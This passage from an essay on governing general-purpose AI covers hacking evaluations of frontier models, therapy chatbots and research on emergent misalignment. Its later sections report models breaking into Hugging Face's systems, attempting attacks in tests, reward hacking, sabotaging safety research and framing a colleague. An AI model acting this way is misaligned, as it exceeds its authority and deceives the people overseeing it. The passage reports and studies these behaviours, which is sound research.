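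*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead. The rules would apply to the largest developers, identified by a measure such as spending on AI research and development, and would cover how each company manages risk across all its work. A company could not avoid them by training a model just under a threshold or keeping it in-house. This approach suits the Hugging Face case, where the security around the research model mattered as much as its weights. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three US congressional proposals that would each let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

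A spending trigger misses small companies. One of them could download a capable open-weight model, remove its safeguards with cheap fine-tuning and release the result. Even if a large developer is well managed, the bank's scoring system may treat applicants unfairly, so a government that regulated companies would still need rules for lending.

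## Hacking ability

Rules that depend on a model's abilities only work if somebody knows what those abilities are. Developers of general-purpose models often discover these abilities after training, and sometimes their customers discover them before the developers do.

### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-002, a language model from the GPT-3 family that seemed bad at arithmetic. It got 17.7 percent right on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that starting each of the model's answers with "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 78.7 percent. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, the same sentence raised the score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent.

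Writing out intermediate steps can help a model solve a problem without any change to its weights. Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 and shares the rest equally among 6 children. A model asked how many rolls each child gets has to reach "3" in one step if it answers immediately. If it first writes that 4 × 12 is 48 and that 48 − 30 is 18, it can use those numbers, because it predicts each new word from all the text so far, including its own.

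The added sentence lowered the score on a set of common-sense questions from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. On MultiArith, other prompts raised the model's score above 78.7 percent. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for better wordings and found one that scored 82.0 percent, and Kojima's team got 93.0 percent by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. More computation also helped. Google's PaLM scored 12.5 percent on GSM8K with a plain prompt and 43.0 percent with "Let's think step by step". It scored 70.1 percent when it also answered each question many times and the most common answer was used.

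A capability evaluation therefore measures a lower bound:

best score with the methods tried ≤ best score with any method

A high score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, unless the answers were in its training data, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt, given the model the right tools, or let it work for long enough. This hardly matters for school arithmetic, but a misleadingly low hacking score could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

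### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that used them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company gave the model only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies.

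Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That is plausible, since a programmer who can work out why a program fails already knows much of what is needed to make it fail on purpose. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

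Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for this, because its *System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. The mix could have included plenty of security-related code even if nobody set out to train a model to hack.

The improvement was abrupt. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When the company asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The test was easier than attacking a real user because it left out some of the browser's protections. Nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws,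 but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the team removed them.

The result for Opus 4.6 also shows that a small test can easily miss a rare success. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a tester who makes ten attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95 percent chance.

### The UK's test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16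 for Opus 4.6. It was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that had defeated the April version. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones too, and that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

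AISI then spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted way in. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| Test network | Model | Successful attempts |
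|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

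Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other caveats. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

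AISI also noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The results are therefore a lower bound on the models' ability in this network, but they are little evidence of how the models would do against a company whose security staff were watching.

The table also makes the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra look bigger than it was. Zero Energy has a single goal, so a model that nearly reaches it fails just as one that makes no progress does. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, instead tested the models on 226 separate challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15 percent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is a big improvement, but the older model clearly had some of the ability already.

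### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Some AI companies decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger precautions, then test new models for them. EU law now requires providers of the most advanced models to test for serious risks, but the companies wrote these thresholds themselves. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can do either of the following:

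- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first applied this definition to GPT-6 Astra. In early August, while Astra was still in development, it did so well in a few days of tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

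OpenAI took these steps before it knew whether Astra met the definition. This was sensible, because tests that give only a lower bound on a model's ability can never prove that it falls short of a threshold. If the model is dangerous, a company that waits for proof will be using it without precautions until it has that proof.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on an existing benchmark of known security flaws. Astra might have learned some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by security experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

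Because of the rating, OpenAI had to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To limit misuse, the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts meant to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also uses filters and watches high-risk accounts more closely.

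OpenAI's models had already taken unauthorised actions in July, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The company still monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. This seems wise, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

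AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from November 10 to 13, and published its findings about two weeks after the model's launch. A typical run takes 15 hours, so four days left little time to look for the best way of using the model.

### Restricted access

Both companies limited who could use the new skills. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers, then to vetted defenders. Anthropic hoped its partners could use Mythos Preview to secure important software before similar models became widely available.

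Restrictions also hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* sorts requests by how likely they are to be innocent. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a computer worm, but security staff sometimes need a working attack to test a system, and they look for flaws all the time. Anthropic chose to monitor its Mythos Preview partners without blocking any of these requests. In models for the general public, it planned to block worms and, in most cases, working attacks. Many defenders have complained that leading models refuse their requests, and OpenAI gave some of them a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. The Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to keep hacking skills out of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

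These decisions depend heavily on the companies' own judgment. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", ran most of the tests and decided when Astra met it. The *System Card* says that Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Under more commercial pressure, Anthropic might have released the model.

Sceptics think the danger was exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that the precautions were unnecessary, because GPT-5.5 came out with safeguards and defenders had already started using Mythos Preview to fix flaws.

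### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Leading AI companies train their models heavily on code, and security flaws are mistakes in code, so the models' hacking ability can fairly be called predictable. OpenAI already had a threshold for hacking ability in 2023, when its models were far below it, and AISI began testing for the ability that same year. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was a notable step up in February 2026. Anyone following these tests could have predicted that a later model would be able to break into a company network.

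It was much harder to predict when a model would become good at hacking, and how good it would be. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 gave little sign that the company's next major model would write working attacks so reliably. AISI built Zero Energy to stay difficult for new models for years, or at least for much longer than it did, and the first models to beat it did so in every completed run. A forecast that is wrong by a few months matters because defenders need time to repair their systems.

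The objection is right about the kind of skill, and testing for dangerous abilities works best when someone has already thought of the danger. Testers found the hacking ability before general release because they knew to look for it. OpenAI had no comparable test for the effect of the prompt "Let's think step by step", which outside researchers discovered on a model that was already on sale.

Narrow models can surprise their makers too. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a model that their company used to design medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but when the researchers had it look for them instead, it proposed thousands within hours, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. They had worked in drug discovery for years but had not thought about this kind of misuse until a security conference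 invited them to. Still, poisons are an obvious thing to check for in a model that designs drugs, and its makers could have tested for them without also considering hacking, fraud and everything else a general-purpose model might do.

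## Emotional support from chatbots

People can also use a general-purpose model for a task that nobody approved it for. Many people tell ChatGPT about loneliness, arguments and suicidal thoughts, although no regulator has assessed it for that use. Developers had already built task-specific programs for emotional support, and the best known of them closed in 2025.

### Woebot

The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot in 2017. The app guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse. If a student typed that she was certain to fail an exam, the app could prompt her to consider whether she was treating a prediction as a fact, then help her write a more balanced version of the thought. Software sorted what users typed, but people had written the replies in advance. Clinicians could therefore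 check the possible replies, though the app could not respond well to messages far outside the script.

In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Molly Vierhile tested Woebot on 70 students. Over two weeks, depression scores fell among students who used it but not among those who got an e-book about depression. The trial was small and short, and Darcy had a stake in the result.

According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the FDA gave Woebot Health's treatment for postpartum depression a Breakthrough Device designation in 2021. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during development, but not permission to sell the product. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the FDA had not evaluated or cleared the company's apps for adults, adolescents and mothers.

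Woebot closed on June 30, 2025. Aguilar (2025) reports that its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, which had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI came out more than a year later.

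The founder's complaint about the regulator has some merit because, as with advice on insulin, the specialised product needed authorisation and the general chatbot did not. But a founder has some incentive to blame the regulator, and competing with a free chatbot that can discuss anything must also have been hard.

### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies, specifically for therapy. They fine-tuned existing language models on conversations the team wrote to reflect good clinical practice. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, said it took five and a half years and more than 100,000 hours of work by over 100 people (quoted in Tomasi, 2025, *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*).

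*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned each person to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

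Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression, anxiety symptoms by 31 percent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 percent. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they overstate the chatbot's effect, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. The 3.7-point difference is a better estimate of Therabot's effect, and it is still a substantial benefit.

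The trial cannot show how much of that benefit came from the therapy and how much from having something attentive to talk to, because people on the waiting list got no chatbot. Staff also supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice. At the same rate, staff at a service with a million users would have to step in about 260,000 times in eight weeks.

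Part of Jacobson's case for Therabot is that human help is scarce. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes him as saying that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But his team warns that generative AI can be dangerous to people in a crisis without a clinician's oversight. Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) reports that Joe Braidwood, who co-founded the therapy app Yara AI, shut it down because he decided it was too dangerous.

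### How many people use ChatGPT this way

Estimates of how often people turn to chatbots for emotional support vary widely with the method. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article based on posts in online forums, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a recipe, so forums are a poor guide to ordinary use.

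Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied a sample of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the study as a privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations. Software removed personal details, and a language model then read each message, along with some of the messages before it, and assigned it a topic. The researchers did not read the messages. To check the model's labels, they compared them with people's labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

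Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages, and games or role-play for another 0.4 percent. With 2.5 billion messages sent daily, 1.9 percent is about 47 million a day. If each person sent ten of them, nearly five million people a day would be discussing their personal lives with ChatGPT. The low percentages therefore don't prove the claim in UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* that AI is not becoming our therapist.

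The true figure is probably higher. Each message got one topic, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged father might count only as writing. The sample also left out users who said they were under 18 and conversations that users had deleted, which may well include some of the most personal ones.

### OpenAI's estimates

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates the percentage of users who showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). The third column multiplies that number by OpenAI's percentages.

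| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the figure for messages about suicide also includes less explicit signs. These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In US surveys, about one in twenty adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

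The estimates are also uncertain, because it is hard to count something so rare. The share of flagged users who really are at risk is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of all users at risk, r is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. Suppose p is 0.15 percent, r is 90 percent and f is only 1 percent. The precision is then about 12 percent. Out of 800 million users, the detector would correctly flag about 1.1 million and wrongly flag about 8 million. Anyone who simply counted the flags would overestimate the problem more than sevenfold. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

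### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently.

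For the October update, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies and reviewed guides for OpenAI that defined good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI then trained its default model, GPT-5, to follow the guides. It also gave users more access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated test on the same subject, 91 percent of the new version's answers were acceptable, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The improvement was larger for psychosis and mania (from 27 to 92 percent) and for emotional reliance (from 50 to 97 percent).

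The model still failed in 9 percent of the conversations about suicide, but OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. A bigger limitation is that the tests measure whether the model follows OpenAI's guides, not whether anyone felt better or stayed safe afterwards. Even the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of the answers.

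There is much less evidence on whether general chatbots help people. Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence on it. But lonely people may have used it more, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. Nobody has published a trial of ChatGPT as emotional support comparable to the Therabot trial, so it could be slightly helping most people who use it this way while seriously harming a few.

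### Laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Several US states passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025 without waiting for better evidence. Illinois banned offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI and restricted what companies could do with users' data.

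These laws mostly target products offered as therapy. They would clearly cover a product like Woebot's, but it is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that gives much the same advice without calling it therapy.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, instead covers systems that are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots with certain limited uses, such as customer service. On a plain reading, the law covers ChatGPT, regardless of the purpose OpenAI states for it. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. From July 2027, they must report annually how often they referred users to crisis services.

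### The lawsuits

In November 2025, private plaintiffs filed seven suits in California claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. That month, New York subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, asking about sycophancy, health data and how ChatGPT treats minors (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

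Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. The complaints also cover poor tax advice and hacking by AI agents, a range of harms that few task-specific products could cause.

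Texas followed with its own lawsuit on October 23. In its petition, the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users and of violating a Texas law on protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

All of these are allegations. OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies (full statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the complaints may rest entirely on events before that launch. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of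 the new protections did not work as intended.

It will often be difficult to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent and some will die however well it responds. But responding well on average would not excuse a conversation in which it helped someone plan a suicide, and the transcripts will be strong evidence of what it wrote.

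In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. FTC (2025) describes this as a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that this investigation began that summer.

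### Responsibility for a use the maker can see

A company can reasonably argue that it should not be held responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose product. Hairdressers hear about their customers' divorces without needing a therapist's licence. If courts made OpenAI liable whenever an emotional conversation went badly, it might train ChatGPT to refuse such conversations and give a hotline number instead. People with nobody else to talk to would then lose something they value.

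But OpenAI, unlike a hairdresser, has millions of these conversations a day, keeps records of them, and can change how the model responds in all of them. It is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, so no other company shares the blame. It published the estimates itself in October 2025, so it can no longer call the use unforeseen. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "can provide a supportive space for people to process what they’re feeling", which comes close to endorsing the use.

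A company should therefore bear more responsibility the more it knows and can change, even if it never advertised the use. But this rule gives companies a reason not to investigate. OpenAI's estimates, for example, are more informative than anything most of its competitors have published, but they will probably help the people suing it. Mandatory reporting, as in California, reduces this problem because companies can no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant.

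The states' deception claims have a similar weakness. They are easier to apply to a general product because they don't depend on what ChatGPT is for, but they rely heavily on what OpenAI promised. A company that promised less would be harder to sue for deception, even if its chatbot were more dangerous.

### Monitoring what people actually do

The maker of a product with no fixed purpose can watch how people use it and set up tests and safeguards for those uses. Random samples would miss most of the rare, serious cases, as they would with medical devices, so software has to search for them first, which produces false alarms.

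Monitoring works best when people state their problem openly. It is worse at detecting risk that builds slowly across many ordinary-looking messages. OpenAI calls this a difficult, long-term challenge, and has since given ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise such risk. Monitoring can also show whether bad replies become more common after an update, but it rarely shows what happened to a user, since someone who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or died.

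It also reduces users' privacy. The method Chatterji's team used is relatively unintrusive, because software read the messages and researchers saw only the totals. But somebody has to read real conversations to check whether a detector for suicidal intent works, and a company that wants to help a particular user has to know which account sent the message. In a proposed class action in 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even if the claim fails, people who believe it may stop being honest with the chatbot, which would make them harder to help.

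Monitoring also starts late. OpenAI published its first estimates of suicidal intent almost three years after launching ChatGPT, while the Dartmouth team had clinicians monitoring its trial from the first day. OpenAI now builds some of its tests from real situations and runs them before each release, and it has added emotional reliance to the standard set. These tests can improve later versions, but people used the earlier versions without that protection.

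## How faults spread across tasks and products

Training a chatbot on computer code can make it worse at an unrelated task it used to do well, such as handling emotional conversations. In this way, a fault can spread from one task to another within the same model. Faults can also spread between organisations. If several of them build products on the same model, those products can all make the same mistakes.

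### Insecure code

In a 2025 study, which *Nature* published in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* when it pursues harmful ends or otherwise behaves against its makers' intentions.

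The model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked those questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the fairer figure.

Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect, so the flaws alone cannot explain it. The model's later behaviour depended on whether it had been trained to help users who asked for flawed code or to slip the same flaws into the software of users who hadn't.

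The effect isn't limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI experiments that trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became misaligned in all eight cases, but not when it was trained on good advice in the same fields. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which people checking the training data are less likely to notice, had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

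### Why a narrow lesson spreads

According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate all sorts of people who write on the web, including cruel and dishonest ones. Later training makes the model write like a helpful assistant, but the other characters remain in the weights. Fine-tuning on insecure code can reduce the loss by strengthening a malicious character, which also affects the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as money, politics and the user's marriage.

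A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a model treats each answer as coming from either a helpful character or a malicious one, and that the odds of the malicious one start at 1 to 1,000. The malicious character writes insecure code half the time, and the helpful one does so by accident 5 percent of the time. Each insecure example then changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.50 / 0.05)

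After three examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds hardly change. The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation fits the result for teaching requests.

A character who is malicious only when writing code would explain the 6,000 examples just as well, and the fault would then stay within programming. But such people are rare in ordinary text, so this character would be much less likely from the start. Anna Soligo and colleagues summed up the idea in the title of a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*.

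### The "toxic persona"

OpenAI's researchers found some direct evidence for this account inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. It gave them 2.1 million features, which they narrowed down in three steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
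2. They strengthened these features in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned ones, to find the ten that changed the behaviour most.
3. They read the texts that activated those ten.

The most influential feature responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. After OpenAI's reasoning models were trained with rewards for bad answers, their written reasoning occasionally referred to playing a "bad boy".

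The team changed the feature and saw the behaviour change, which is better evidence than a correlation. But they found the feature by examining models that were already misaligned, so it might be a result of the training rather than something that existed before it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by extracting the persona before any harmful fine-tuning and using random alterations as a control. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. The account is plausible and well supported in GPT-4o, but researchers have not settled how well it describes other models.

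The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. When OpenAI trained models on a mix of good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad examples, even though the models' answers still passed every test. The answers became misaligned once a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, in the training data was bad.

### Repair by further training

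OpenAI could also reverse the effect with little data. It took the model it had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, so good behaviour can spread between tasks too. However, the health advice mostly stopped the fault from spreading and did not remove it, as the model that got this advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that got secure code.

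Such quick repairs may be less reliable than they look. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples seemed to fix the model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

### Cheating in training

Few companies would deliberately fine-tune a model on insecure code, but many train models with reinforcement learning, which can accidentally reward cheating. In *reward hacking*, a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, it may write a program that exits before the tests run, so no test can fail.

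In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own programming exercises became much more broadly misaligned, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the exercises. The model still cheated, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Similarly, training models on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment when a teacher had asked for the code in the training examples.

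Other researchers have had mixed results. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), describes a repeat of Anthropic's experiment at AISI with four models whose weights are public. The models usually learned to cheat, but only some became misaligned in other ways. One model gave misaligned answers to 2.5 percent of the questions from Betley's study, but in 65 percent of trials in another test, it framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own trading programme.

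Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread and Anthropic's remedy in Llama-3.3-70B, using programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. They then tried to apply the remedy in advance by training the model, before it learned to cheat, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A company therefore can't safely rely on a model's stated view of a fault to predict how the fault will spread.

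### How common it is

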